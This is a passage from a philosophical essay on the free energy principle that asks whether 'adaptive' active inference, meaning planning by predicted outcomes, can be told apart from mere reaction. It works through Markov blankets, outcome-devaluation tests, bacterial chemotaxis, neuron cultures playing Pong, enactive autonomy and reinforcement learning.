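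Whether an animal counts as engaging in mere or adaptive active inference could easily depend on how an observer describes it. Suppose an animal turns away from the sound of water by reflex. One biologist says that the sound triggers the turn. Another describes the animal as having a generative model and two policies, with the scores worked out earlier, 0 for staying back and 0.43 for walking along the edge. With a precision of 20, an animal that planned this way would stay back 99.98% of the time. Watching the animal at its usual river would hardly help anyone choose between the two descriptions, yet it engages in mere active inference under the first and adaptive active inference under the second.

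### Being a model and containing one

Kirchhoff and colleagues separate two claims. The first is that an organism is a model of its niche, as the body of a fish is a model of the water it lives in. The second is that the organism also encodes or represents its niche. They warn against confusing the two, and write that the free energy principle implies only the first.

Planning requires more than being a good model of the world. The reflex animal is a good model of a world in which animals of its kind drown in rivers, because that regularity is built into its ears and legs, but it doesn't compare options. Similarly, a fish's tail has the same shape whether the fish is about to turn left or right. To choose between the two turns by their results, the fish would need an internal state, like the jumping pendulum's, that varies with what the fish expects from each turn and affects its choice.

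The riverbank argument seems to require this too, because the animal has to assess the water from dry land. It must also assess what an action would bring about. A crow might learn to expect worms when people carry umbrellas, because both follow from rain. This correlation would help it find worms, but a plan to bring them up by stealing an umbrella would fail.

Researchers disagree about whether an internal state that does this job counts as a representation. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, in *A tale of two densities*, argue that the generative models of active inference are control systems and not "structural representations". Defenders of structural representations say that these share a structure with what they stand for, and that the organism can exploit this similarity, use the representations "offline" and detect errors in them. Ramstead and colleagues deny that generative models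 have these properties, and say that the models realise belief-guided policy selection.

But selecting a policy by its predicted outcome seems to involve at least offline use. An animal that compares two ways past a river uses a prediction about water it is not in. Planning requires that prediction whether we call it a representation or part of a control system.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

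Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, find a similar confusion between description and reality in the use of Markov blankets. They distinguish Pearl blankets from Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a network of variables that a scientist uses to represent something. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings, like a cell membrane. The mathematics supports only Pearl blankets. Establishing a Friston blanket requires further assumptions about the world, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the philosophical conclusions then depend mostly on those assumptions.

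Their main example is Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup" of interacting particles. Friston found the blanket in three steps:

1. He recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically.
2. He picked out the eight most densely connected particles and called them internal.
3. He traced the particles that influenced these eight, the particles they influenced, and any others that influenced the latter. These made up the blanket.

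When plotted, the result looks like a cell with a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, since most of the interactions were short-range. They also object that the simulation included Newtonian forces, which Friston left out of the record without giving a reason. More generally, choosing different variables as "internal" produces a different blanket, so someone has to decide what is inside before identifying the blanket.

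Bruineberg and colleagues describe two research programmes. In "inference with a model", a scientist uses a probabilistic model to describe a system, or tries to discover which model an agent uses to infer the state of its environment. In "inference within a model", the system physically is the model, and the blanket is the system's literal boundary.

The 2018 distinction draws on both programmes. The claim that each pendulum is a model of the other belongs to the second. The question of whether an animal compares possible actions belongs to the first, where researchers can study it without deciding whether Markov blankets are real. For example, a neuroscientist can study whether a rat compares the two arms of a maze without knowing whether the rat's statistical boundary runs along its skin or the tips of its whiskers.

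### When a system can be read as making inferences

Even describing a system as performing inference is accurate only under certain mathematical conditions. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) found that the literature sometimes defines a Markov blanket by the absence of direct influence between inside and outside, and sometimes by their statistical independence once the blanket's state is known.

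Biehl and colleagues prove that neither condition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has a single variable of each of the four kinds. The external and internal variables don't directly influence each other, but the paper's figures imply that they still have a correlation of about 0.15 when the blanket's state is known. This is possible because the blanket's present state doesn't contain all the information about what passed through it earlier, and that past still affects both variables.

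In the example of the shivering animal, the divergence between beliefs and posterior fell to zero once the animal had updated. Biehl and colleagues also show that the original argument for the principle doesn't guarantee this. Even if a system meets both conditions and its motion follows the free energy equations, the beliefs assigned to it can be arbitrarily far from the posterior.

Later versions of the principle attach beliefs to the most likely internal state for each blanket state, instead of to the actual internal state. The counterexamples about beliefs don't apply to these versions. But the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so Biehl and colleagues question whether the beliefs still belong to the inside of the system.

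Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that some of these observations are correct but that "none confound" the principle. The principle applies only to systems that meet both conditions, which early papers had not made explicit. They call the unlimited gap between beliefs and posterior unremarkable in itself, and use it to discuss the difference between exact and approximate inference. Their reply is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it makes the principle less general, because a system must now do more than persist for the principle to apply.

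It is unclear how many systems qualify. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest kind to which the principle could apply. The required conditions held only within a very narrow range, where the agent and its environment influenced each other symmetrically. Living things rarely have this symmetry with their environments. For example, a tree strongly affects what a bird sees, but the bird's eye has almost no effect on the tree.

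Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, responded by working out exactly when limited coupling produces a blanket. Their result covers linear and non-linear systems whose long-run distribution is normal (Gaussian). They leave the question of whether realistic systems meet these conditions to future work.

Aguilera and colleagues also object that the principle describes a system's average motion for a given blanket state, whereas what the system does next depends on its history. They compare this to the claim that members of a population act, on average, to maximise the number of genes they pass on. Even if true, that claim would be of little help in predicting what a particular animal will do. In one of their examples, a two-variable system spirals towards its resting point while the average flow points away from it. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*,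 Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) acknowledge that earlier papers were ambiguous about this flow, but argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprisal and free energy, especially where their minima lie.

If these criticisms are right, they damage mere active inference more than adaptive active inference, because mere active inference was supposed to hold of anything with a Markov blanket. Biehl and colleagues note that their objections don't affect work that assumes from the start that an agent minimises expected free energy. For example, a heating controller programmed to compare forecasts does so whether or not its casing is a Markov blanket.

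### Ideal gases and spherical cows

Kirchhoff, the first author of the 2018 paper, has since argued that no brain literally computes. In *The Idealized Mind*, Kirchhoff (2025) compares computation in the brain to an ideal gas, an imaginary gas that physicists use to predict how real gases behave. On his view, representation and information processing are also "abstract explanatory devices" that scientists use to describe and predict. According to *Response to Karl Friston*, he argues in the book's ninth chapter that explaining the brain by generative models and probabilistic inference requires idealising it.

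Friston responds in *The Physics of 'As If'* by asking whether the free energy principle contains any "spherical cows", meaning unrealistic simplifications that make a problem easier to solve. He answers yes and no. In his view, a brain that behaves "as if" it were making inferences is mathematically equivalent to one that is making them. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, and at that scale the description is exact, although anyone planning to land there would need to know about the craters. Similarly, he argues, at the scale of populations of neurons, one can describe the brain's dynamics exactly as inference under a generative model.

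Even if this is right and the brain meets the necessary conditions, an exact equivalence would still leave open whether the brain compares possible futures. Light passing from air into water takes the quickest path, and a physicist can calculate that path exactly by comparing it with slower ones, but nobody concludes that the light considered the alternatives. Friston himself says that the equivalence allows several interpretations.

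His point about scale is more useful for the distinction between mere and adaptive active inference. An observer can choose the scale of a description without choosing what is true at that scale. The craters don't disappear when an astronomer ignores them. Similarly, no single transistor in a computer compares chess moves, but the program does, even if an engineer studies only the transistors.

If brains have generative models only by idealisation, as Kirchhoff holds, then no animal literally satisfies the 2018 definition. A planning controller might, because his claim is about brains, and the controller's software does store forecasts and compare them. The distinction, which he helped draw to explain the autonomy of living things, would then apply literally to a household appliance but only as an idealisation to animals.

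Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, suggests that such idealisations can stay useful as the "if" part of a conditional with measurable consequences, and he thinks one can be a scientific realist without taking them literally. For example, if an animal were a planner, it would try another route as soon as it saw that its usual one was closed, a prediction that would hold for only some animals.

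The ideal gas law works well for nitrogen at room temperature and badly for steam that is about to condense. The difference is due largely to how strongly the molecules attract one another, which doesn't depend on the physicist. Similarly, there could be a fact about which animals are organised and behave like planners, even if none fits the idealisation perfectly. That would make the distinction factual, but probably also a matter of degree.

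### Two machines at a junction

Suppose two machines visit the same maze every day. At a junction, the left passage leads to a cup of juice, the middle passage leads to the same cup by a longer route, and the right passage leads to a cup of water. Both machines have a penalty of 1 nat for juice and 2 for water, and the longer walk adds 0.5. The outcomes are certain, so each passage's total penalty is also its expected free energy.

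The first machine uses a lookup table. It has learned a score for each passage from experience (1 for left, 1.5 for middle and 2 for right), and it takes the passage with the lowest score, so it always goes left. The second machine also always goes left, but it is a planner. It stores where each passage leads and a penalty for each drink, and it recalculates the scores from these on every visit.

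Now someone gives each machine a taste of spoiled juice outside the maze, which raises the penalty for juice to 4. The planner turns right on its next visit. The other machine still goes left, because none of its three numbers has changed. If each number moves a tenth of the way towards the penalty received, this machine visits the spoiled juice six times, twice by the longer route, before it tries the water.

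Psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation, on rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing away from the lever, for instance by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses less before it could learn by pressing that the lever now brings bad food, its behaviour probably depends on a prediction of what the lever produces.

In another test, the juice is fresh but a door blocks the left passage. The planner takes the middle passage, while the machine with the table drives into the door. The planner goes right when the juice is bad and takes the middle passage when the way to good juice is blocked, so the two tests together show that it doesn't simply try something else whenever conditions change.

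An engineer can also look inside the machines. While the planner is going left, it still stores the prediction that the right passage leads to water. But the lookup table has a number for the right passage too, so finding a variable about an option not taken doesn't distinguish the two. Showing that changing the variable changes the choice doesn't distinguish them either, because both machines turn right if the engineer swaps their entries for left and right.

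The planner differs from the other machine in how its predictions combine with its preferences. After the swap, it expects juice on the right and water on the left, so it goes left if the juice is spoiled. The other machine still goes right, because its numbers don't include predictions of what it will find.

| What the experimenter changes | Next turn with the lookup table | Next turn with the planner |
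|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Left | Left |
| The juice has spoiled | Left | Right |
| A door closes the left passage | Left, into the door | Middle |
| Entries for left and right swapped | Right | Right |
| Entries swapped and the juice has spoiled | Right | Left |

These results don't depend on how an observer describes the machines. Someone could write a planning model that fits the lookup table's result in the first row, as the second biologist did for the reflex animal, but that model would predict the wrong turn once the juice spoiled. The biologists could run a similar test by playing a recording of running water on a dry hillside that the animal knows well. A reflex animal would turn round, while one that plans would have no reason to, because it knows there is no river there.

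A designer could defeat the behavioural tests with a larger table. With ten drinks, each fresh or spoiled, and ten doors, each open or closed, the table would need 1,048,576 rows to cover every combination, but it could match the planner in all of them. Changes that neither the designer nor past experience could have covered are therefore better evidence. Theorists have proved related results about trained agents that can achieve many different goals. The internal test is harder to defeat with a larger table, because changing the planner's single entry for where the right passage leads affects its choices across many combinations of doors and drinks, while changing one row of the table affects only that row.

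The internal test has its own difficulty in animals, because an observer with enough freedom to interpret brain activity could find a "prediction" almost anywhere, just as one could read a belief about the next twelve hours of heating into a thermostat's coil. To rule this out, experimenters would have to alter the activity that supposedly carries a prediction and show that the effect on choice depends on what the animal currently wants. They could do this without deciding whether the brain literally computes.

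Failing a test is weaker evidence than passing one. A planner that hasn't noticed the door will drive into it too, and one with a wrong map may take a worse route. Many animals also seem to plan at first and then form habits, so a rat might pass the devaluation test after a few days of training and fail it after several weeks.

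## Cells, and whether planning marks the living

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a difficult case for the distinction between mere and adaptive active inference. Kirchhoff and colleagues write that "a biological system must possess a generative model with temporal depth", and they treat the ability to choose between possible futures as the mark of autonomous, living organisation. *E. coli* is alive, but it may not have this ability. If it doesn't, the criterion excludes an enormous number of living things. Loosening the criterion to include *E. coli* may also include machines that nobody considers alive.

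An inherited reflex can keep an organism alive without any planning, so a microbe's survival doesn't show whether it plans. The evidence has to come from what microbes do and how they do it.

### How *E. coli* finds food

An *E. coli* cell swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. When the motors at their base turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight "run" that lasts about a second. When some of the motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off in a new, nearly random direction.

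The cell finds food by tumbling less often when conditions are improving. It is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares the present with the recent past:

1. Receptors on its surface bind food molecules. The more they bind, the less they activate an enzyme inside the cell.
2. That enzyme activates a messenger protein, which makes the motors reverse. A sudden rise in food therefore means fewer tumbles.
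3. Other enzymes slowly add small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors or remove them. This returns the receptors to their usual level of activity, whatever the concentration.
4. Because the tags change slowly, their number reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, while the binding reflects the concentration now. The rate of tumbling depends on the difference.

A small bias in run length is enough to bring a cell to food. Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres a second along a narrow channel with food at one end, and after each tumble it is equally likely to face either way. If its runs last 1.3 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it, an average pair of runs takes it 26 micrometres forwards and 20 back. It moves 6 micrometres closer to the food every 2.3 seconds without choosing a direction.

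The methyl groups give the cell a memory, but no known part of this mechanism depends on what the cell would find in a direction it hasn't tried. When researchers suddenly mix the bacteria into a uniformly richer solution, the cells swim smoothly for a while in whatever direction they are facing, although no direction is better. In the 1960s, Julius Adler found that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swam towards it. This resembles the test with the spoiled juice, because the sugar was worthless to those cells. Neither result is decisive alone, since a planner can have a wrong model or a fixed preference for galactose. Together with the chemistry, though, they suggest that *E. coli* finds food without comparing predicted outcomes.

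Kiverstein and colleagues nevertheless use this behaviour, called chemotaxis, to illustrate adaptive active inference. They describe a simulation by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues in which an agent uses expected free energy to choose between running and tumbling. While running has little expected value, the agent tumbles and learns what tumbling does. Once it has little left to learn from tumbling, it runs. The agent achieves at least some chemotaxis.

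The simulation shows that an agent that plans can swim like a bacterium, which doesn't establish that real bacteria plan. A biologist could also write a planning model for the animal that turns away from running water. The simulated agent also has to learn what a tumble does, whereas a real cell is born with its bias. Kiverstein and colleagues offer the simulation only as a proof of concept for a kind of agency based on behaviour, not as a model of how living things maintain themselves.

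They also suggest that the simulated agent uses changes in its free energy as feedback, where a fall means that things are going well and a rise signals a threat. A bacterium that compares two concentrations has similar information, but only about the past. If following a trend were enough for adaptive active inference, *E. coli* would qualify, but so would a thermostat modified to also turn on the heater whenever the room has cooled by half a degree in ten minutes. That thermostat can respond while the room is still warm, but it never compares a future with the heater on to one with the heater off.

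### Microbes that prepare for what usually comes next

Some microbes respond to a change before it arrives. Brunke and Hube (2014), in *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections*, call this adaptive prediction. For example, a microbe might start collecting iron while it is still plentiful because the microbe's current surroundings usually precede a shortage.

In 2008, Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested *E. coli* for this kind of behaviour. *The cognitive cell* explains the reasoning behind the test. *E. coli* lives in water and soil as well as in the gut. When a mammal swallows it, the cell first warms to 37 °C in the mouth and later reaches the gut, which has almost no oxygen. A cell that prepared in advance would therefore respond to warmth as if oxygen were about to run out.

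According to *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, either heat shock or low oxygen made the bacteria turn on both the genes that respond to heat and those that respond to low oxygen. But after the bacteria had evolved in a laboratory with repeated heat shocks and plenty of oxygen, the two responses no longer occurred together.

The first half of this result fits the idea of prediction better than the second. Warmth comes before the loss of oxygen, so it can serve as a warning. But a cell that turns on its heat genes in response to low oxygen isn't preparing for the next stage of the journey, because the warmth has already come. The pattern may simply reflect the fact that the two conditions usually occur together.

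A 2009 study by Amir Mitchell and colleagues gives stronger evidence, because it found responses that work in only one direction, whereas a general alarm would have worked in both. *E. coli* in the gut usually meets the sugar lactose before it meets maltose. Lactose turned on some of the genes for using maltose, but maltose did not turn on the genes for using lactose. Bacteria that had evolved with lactose but no maltose lost this early activation of the maltose genes. The pattern in domesticated yeast was similar. Stresses typical of early fermentation made it resistant to later ones, but the later stresses did not protect it against the earlier ones.

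It is less clear whether the cell or natural selection does the predicting. Tagkopoulos and colleagues described their result as a form of associative learning. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* explains that such learning requires a way to record how features of the world vary together. A dog that hears a bell before dinner records this within its own lifetime by strengthening connections between its neurons. A single *E. coli* cell inherits the link between warmth and a subsequent lack of oxygen, so it doesn't have to experience one followed by the other.

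Selection can create or remove such a link without any cell learning anything. Suppose half the cells in a flask turn on their low-oxygen genes whenever it gets warm. If the flask never runs out of oxygen, this response is useless, and suppose it reduces their growth by 2% in each generation. After 100 generations, these cells make up only 12% of the population, so the population responds to warmth differently even though no individual cell has changed how it responds.

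The raw material for a new link is probably common. *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* notes that proteins that control genes often bind to the wrong stretch of DNA as well as the right one. If one of these accidental bindings turns on a useful gene slightly early, selection can strengthen the binding.

*Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, which looked for anticipation among seven carbon sources, also credits the species' long history in the gut. It argues that a microbe has no neurons to rewire, so the change must be genetic or epigenetic. An epigenetic change affects how a cell uses its genes without altering their sequence, and a cell can sometimes acquire one during its life and pass it on. A single cell that acquired a new link this way would itself have learned to predict. But it would still make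 only one forecast, and adaptive active inference requires comparing the forecasts for different actions.

Cyanobacteria show the same difference. These microbes photosynthesise by day, and some also convert nitrogen from the air into a usable form with an enzyme that oxygen inhibits. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* reports that, because photosynthesis releases oxygen, these species increase their supply of the enzyme just before dark. They keep time with an internal clock made of proteins, so part of the cell varies with what is about to happen. But the clock doesn't consider alternatives, any more than a timer does when it starts a heater before the house gets cold.

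According to *Biological Prescience*, some organisms switch at random between responses when conditions change too erratically to predict. Selection can therefore produce microbes that react to changes, anticipate them or switch at random, but none of these experiments shows a microbe comparing its options.

### Neurons that play Pong

Larger groups of cells might do what a single cell doesn't. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues reported that neurons in a dish had learned to play Pong, a video game where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They grew human or mouse neurons on an array of electrodes. Some electrodes stimulated the culture in a pattern that depended on the ball's position, and the neurons' activity at other electrodes moved the paddle. The culture received a brief, regular stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and unpredictable noise when it missed, and the game restarted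 after each miss. Kagan and colleagues found signs of learning within five minutes that did not appear in the control conditions.

Friston and colleagues, in a 2023 paper co-authored by Kagan, explain why the cultures received noise when they missed. Nobody can reward a dish of neurons, because nobody knows what it would find rewarding. But the free energy principle implies that such a network should avoid surprise. They conclude that reinforcement learning can't explain the cultures' behaviour.

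The lack of a known reward doesn't establish that the culture plans, since noise could improve its play without the culture predicting anything. Suppose the neurons have two possible wirings, one that hits the ball 60% of the time and one that hits it 30% of the time, and the culture is equally likely to start with either. Every miss has a one in ten chance of scrambling the connections, which then settle into either wiring with equal probability. The better wiring lasts longer because it misses less often. In the long run the culture spends 64% of its time with that wiring, and its overall success rate rises from 45% to 49%. *E. coli* finds food in much the same way, changing direction at random when things get worse. We don't know whether real cultures work like this, but improvement alone can't rule it out.

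Other scientists objected to Kagan and colleagues' use of "sentient", which normally implies feeling. Friston and colleagues respond that they mean something narrower and leave open whether their approach could ever explain subjective experience. That answers part of the objection, but their paper defines the narrower meaning in two ways. The introduction defines sentient behaviour as the capacity to respond appropriately to sensory disturbances, as opposed to merely reacting, while the glossary defines it as planning based on the predicted consequences of actions. *E. coli* arguably meets the first definition but apparently not the second, so the two definitions draw different boundaries.

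To support their claim about planning, Friston and colleagues simulated the experiment with an agent that learned the game from scratch by minimising free energy. The agent reproduced the cultures' behaviour. It failed when they made the game harder, but played well again once they let it work backwards from an intended goal. They therefore suggest that the cultures may be sentient but not intentional.

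The simulation shows that planning could explain what the cultures did, but it doesn't rule out simpler explanations such as the random rewiring above. The harder game shows a limit of the simulated agent, which applies to the neurons only if they work the same way.

A version of the spoiled-juice test might help. Experimenters could record one burst of noise and play it repeatedly to a trained culture, outside the game, until the noise became predictable, then use the same recording to mark every miss. If the culture had been hitting the ball because it expected a miss to bring surprise, its performance should drop as soon as the game resumed, but it should hold up at first if the noise had only shaped the culture's connections.

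Even a clear result would not connect planning with staying alive. The neurons survive because technicians keep them warm and fed, and they would survive just as well if they missed every ball.

### Closure, adaptivity and sense-making

Kirchhoff and colleagues also connect their distinction with enactivism, a school of thought in philosophy and cognitive science that treats life and mind as continuous. It grew out of work by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living cell as a network of processes that continually produces itself and separates itself from its surroundings.

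Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, in *Laying down a forking path* (2022), define enactive autonomy by two conditions. One is operational closure, which means that every process in the system depends on at least one other process in it and helps sustain at least one other. An operationally closed system can still take in food and give off heat, as a cell does. The other is precariousness, which means that the processes would run down without one another's support.

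Di Paolo (2005) introduced a further requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system detects whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of what it can survive, and acts to reverse direction if it is moving towards them. Suppose a cell dies if its energy reserve falls below 10 units. Two such cells each have 14 units, but one is losing 2 an hour and the other is gaining. The first will reach the limit in two hours. A mechanism that responded only to the level of the reserve would treat the two cells alike, whereas an adaptive one would respond to the first cell's decline before it reached the limit.

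Such a system engages in sense-making when it treats events as good or bad for its own continued existence. Sugar, for example, matters to a hungry bacterium but not to a pebble.

Kirchhoff and colleagues quote Di Paolo's definition of sense-making, in which an organism can tell apart the "virtual" implications of encounters that are otherwise equally viable. They take "virtual" to mean "probabilistic" and associate sense-making with adaptive active inference. As in their argument from survival, they hold that an organism in a changing environment needs a generative model of its future.

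This last step requires more than Di Paolo's definition does. Swimming towards food and swimming away from it may be equally safe for a bacterium at the moment, but the bacterium distinguishes them by tumbling less often when it swims towards food. It needs a memory of the last few seconds to do this, but it doesn't need to predict the results of different actions. Enactivists often give chemotaxis as their leading example of adaptivity, so sense-making apparently doesn't require adaptive active inference.

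Adaptive active inference doesn't guarantee sense-making either. The heating controller that plans from the weather forecast compares predicted outcomes, but its parts do not produce or sustain one another, and a cold room does not threaten it.

The bacterium's receptors could be said to embody a model of a world in which rising concentrations lead to food, but this makes the bacterium a model of its surroundings only in the sense that a fish is a model of water, which doesn't involve planning. The connection between the bacterium's response and its survival can also be indirect. Adler's mutants responded to a trend in the concentration of a sugar they couldn't use, and the response is adaptive in normal cells only because selection has matched it to something they can use.

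### Why a Markov blanket is not enough

Kirchhoff and colleagues also propose that a Markov blanket gives a statistical formulation of operational closure. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that closure concerns which processes sustain which others, whereas a blanket concerns which variables are independent of each other.

A crystal that forms in a solution organises itself and keeps its structure, but it doesn't continually rebuild the processes that made it. Many bacteria also protect their identity inside the cell, using a system called CRISPR to destroy the DNA of invading viruses once it has crossed the membrane. A cell produces its own membrane, whereas a theorist who applies the free energy principle assumes that a Markov blanket exists.

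Di Paolo and colleagues consider a second conflict more serious. They argue that adaptivity rules out a steady state by definition, because a system can escape a fatal tendency only by changing the laws or conditions that govern its behaviour. They mention learning to walk, forming a habit and metamorphosis as processes that change an organism's range of possibilities.

Chemotaxis suggests that the conflict is not quite a matter of definition. If a biologist treats the number of methyl groups on a bacterium's receptors as a fixed setting, each change in it changes the law that connects food with tumbling. If the biologist treats it as one of the cell's variables, a single unchanging law covers the whole process. The bacterium is adaptive under either description. Metamorphosis is harder to describe with a single law, because a caterpillar has no wings whose movements could be included from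 the start.

Kiverstein and colleagues respond that the principle's models are idealisations, so a real organism can violate a model's assumptions for a while and still fit the model on average. They call it a "literalist fallacy" to expect the organism to have every property of the model. They apply this argument to the steady state and to Aguilera and colleagues' finding that the mathematics requires the agent and its environment to influence each other symmetrically. Enactivists hold that an agent breaks this symmetry by changing the terms on which it interacts with its surroundings.

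The reply protects the models as approximations, but if organisms act as agents precisely when they depart from the average, a theory of the average leaves out the moments that matter most here. Di Paolo and colleagues had already objected to this kind of defence. They compare it to defending a theory that assumes the Earth is flat, which works well over short distances but can't by itself be used to work out how short they must be.

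Their third, milder complaint is that the environment does more than inform an organism. A glass of water quenches thirst, and weightlessness makes an astronaut's bones less dense without "telling" the body anything. They think the free energy principle might meet this challenge. It probably can, since a blanket's sensory states only have to be states that the outside world affects, and a drink of water affects the body as surely as a sound does. Calling these states "sensory" makes the influence look like a message.

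They direct these criticisms at the principle as it stood in 2022 and don't claim that a later version could never answer them. The path-based version, for example, doesn't require a steady state, though it still assumes a constant flow over some period.

### Autonomy without planning

Kirchhoff had already revised his own view in a 2021 paper with van Es. The ability to modulate one's dealings with the environment had distinguished adaptive from mere active inference, but they describe it as only a contingent feature of autonomous systems. They define autonomy by operational closure and precariousness instead.

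A cell satisfies this definition through a loop of three processes. Its metabolism produces the materials for its membrane. The membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves. This controlled exchange brings in the nutrients and energy that the metabolism and membrane need. A pebble on a beach has no such loop. Flowing water carries the pebble, and collisions with other stones wear it into shape, but this wearing doesn't keep the water flowing or supply more stones.

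This criterion solves the problem of the bacterium, which is autonomous whether or not it plans, and it excludes the heating controller. But it may include a candle flame. Its heat melts and vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. Each process sustains another, and all of them stop if one does. On Friston's account, a flame has no Markov blanket but a pebble does, so on this reading the two criteria give opposite results for both.

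An enactivist can exclude the flame by adding adaptivity, because a flame does nothing to avoid running out of wax.

| System | Closed and precarious? | Acts on trends that threaten it? | Compares predicted outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | Apparently | No | No |
| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes, by following chemical cues | No good evidence |
| Heating controller that plans | No | No, it regulates a room | Yes |
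| Human being | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two columns together pick out the living things in this table. The third, which contains the 2018 criterion, does not.

Whether the free energy principle can express the new criterion is a separate question. Van Es and Kirchhoff try to represent each process in a cell by its own Markov blanket, with a larger blanket around them all. They admit that a beach of pebbles has the same nested structure. They also cannot translate "A sustains B" as "A and B influence each other", because one process can sustain another without receiving anything directly in return, and two processes that influence each other may be harming each other.

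Their treatment of precariousness also implies that if one process stops, the processes that depend on it enter very surprising states, which should make them stop too, and so on until the whole cell fails. But real cells often have backups. A bacterium with two proteins for taking in the same nutrient may survive the loss of one. Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the principle can reproduce only a limited version of autonomy. The cell is identified using the enactive definition and then redescribed in terms of blankets.

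In a related objection, the philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that organisms are intrinsically unstable and constantly replace their material, so a theorist must know how an organism is organised before deciding where to draw its blanket. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that an unstable structure that lasts only through its own activity is what they mean by an autonomous one. This is good reason to think they and Nave agree about organisms, but it doesn't explain how a theorist could find the organisation by looking for blankets.

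Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* uses the same instability to argue against the free energy framework as a whole. *E. coli* illustrates the difficulty. In rich conditions a cell can divide every twenty minutes or so, leaving two cells and no single continuation of the first. A long-run average describes the lineage more naturally than it describes any cell in it.

### Habits in place of a metabolism

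If life requires a network that produces itself, building an artificial agent with its own goals looks very hard. Kiverstein and colleagues consider a way round this. They want to solve what they call the problem of meaning, which is how an artificial agent could be the source of its own values and needs, and so have a point of view from which some things matter more than others.

Kiverstein and colleagues, building on earlier work by Di Paolo, propose giving robots habits instead of a metabolism. A habit can sustain itself in roughly the way a cell does. Drinking coffee every morning strengthens the bodily processes that make a person drink coffee the next morning, and the habit fades if the person stops. Kiverstein and colleagues call a stable network of such habits sensorimotor autonomy. Its norms can differ from those of survival, since smoking sustains the habit but harms the smoker.

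Suppose a cleaning robot has a habit of following walls. The habit's strength falls by a tenth each day and rises by 1 unit each day the robot follows a wall, so with daily practice it settles at 10 units just after each round. If the robot follows walls only while the strength is above 5, an obstacle that blocks its way for a week will end the habit, because seven missed days reduce the strength to about 4.8. The habit is precarious and depends on its own exercise. But a single habit is still far from the rich network that Kiverstein and colleagues have in mind, and it is hard to see why losing it would matter to the robot.

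Kiverstein and colleagues argue informally that adaptive active inference may provide the mathematics for sensorimotor autonomy, and they leave the models to future research. They also acknowledge that most active inference models pose a practical obstacle, because the designer writes a list of policies and the agent only chooses among them. The animal in the riverbank example could walk along the edge or stay back because those were the only options it was given. A designer who decides which actions an agent may consider has already decided much of what is relevant to it. Kiverstein and colleagues hope that an agent with a history of habits would find some actions relevant without searching through all the others.

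This hope is hard to reconcile with the definition of adaptive active inference. Habits can displace planning, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The robot's wall-following also grows stronger with use, regardless of the outcome. If habits are to give an agent its values while planning guides its actions, a model has to show how the agent can tell when a habit no longer serves it. *E. coli* does not face this problem, because natural selection eliminates cells with bad habits.

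## Reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program acts, and the designer's scoring rule returns a number called the reward. A program that plays Pong might get one point for each ball it hits. Training adjusts the program to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting less than earlier ones. This produces a learned policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

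Many of these methods estimate the value of an action, which is the total reward the program can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. Model-free methods learn values, or the policy itself, directly from experience. Model-based methods use a model of how actions change the situation, and the program either learns that model or gets it from its designer.

Q-learning is model-free. After each action, the program changes one entry in its table of values:

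new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discounted value of the best next action − old value)

Suppose a Q-learner at a junction values left at 10 and right at 6, and each trip ends at the end of the passage, so there is no next action to count. Left now pays 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, every trip left takes a tenth off its value:

10 → 9 → 8.1 → 7.29 → 6.56 → 5.90

The program must go left five more times before it switches to right. An agent that plans with a model switches as soon as something corrects its model, as the planner in the maze did after tasting spoiled juice elsewhere.

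The planner's advantage is that it can use information it did not get by taking the action. If it can learn about the change only by going left, and each trip moves its estimate by a tenth, it also needs five trips.

### Whether reinforcement learning can explain planning

Friston and colleagues' description of Q-learning as reactive is fair, but they also claim, much more broadly, that "neither sentient nor intentional behaviour can be explained by reinforcement learning". In their terms, this means that reinforcement learning cannot explain planning by predicted outcomes or planning back from a goal.

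Nine of the paper's thirteen authors list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that develops AI based on active inference. Another, Kagan, is at Cortical Labs, a company that works with cultured neurons. VERSES would benefit if active inference could do something its main rival could not, though that doesn't make the claim wrong.

The claim conflicts with the same paper's discussion, where Friston and colleagues write that model-based reinforcement learning selects actions "after simulating possible futures", which is very close to their own definition of sentient behaviour. Their simulations don't settle the matter, because they compare active inference agents that have intended goals with ones that don't.

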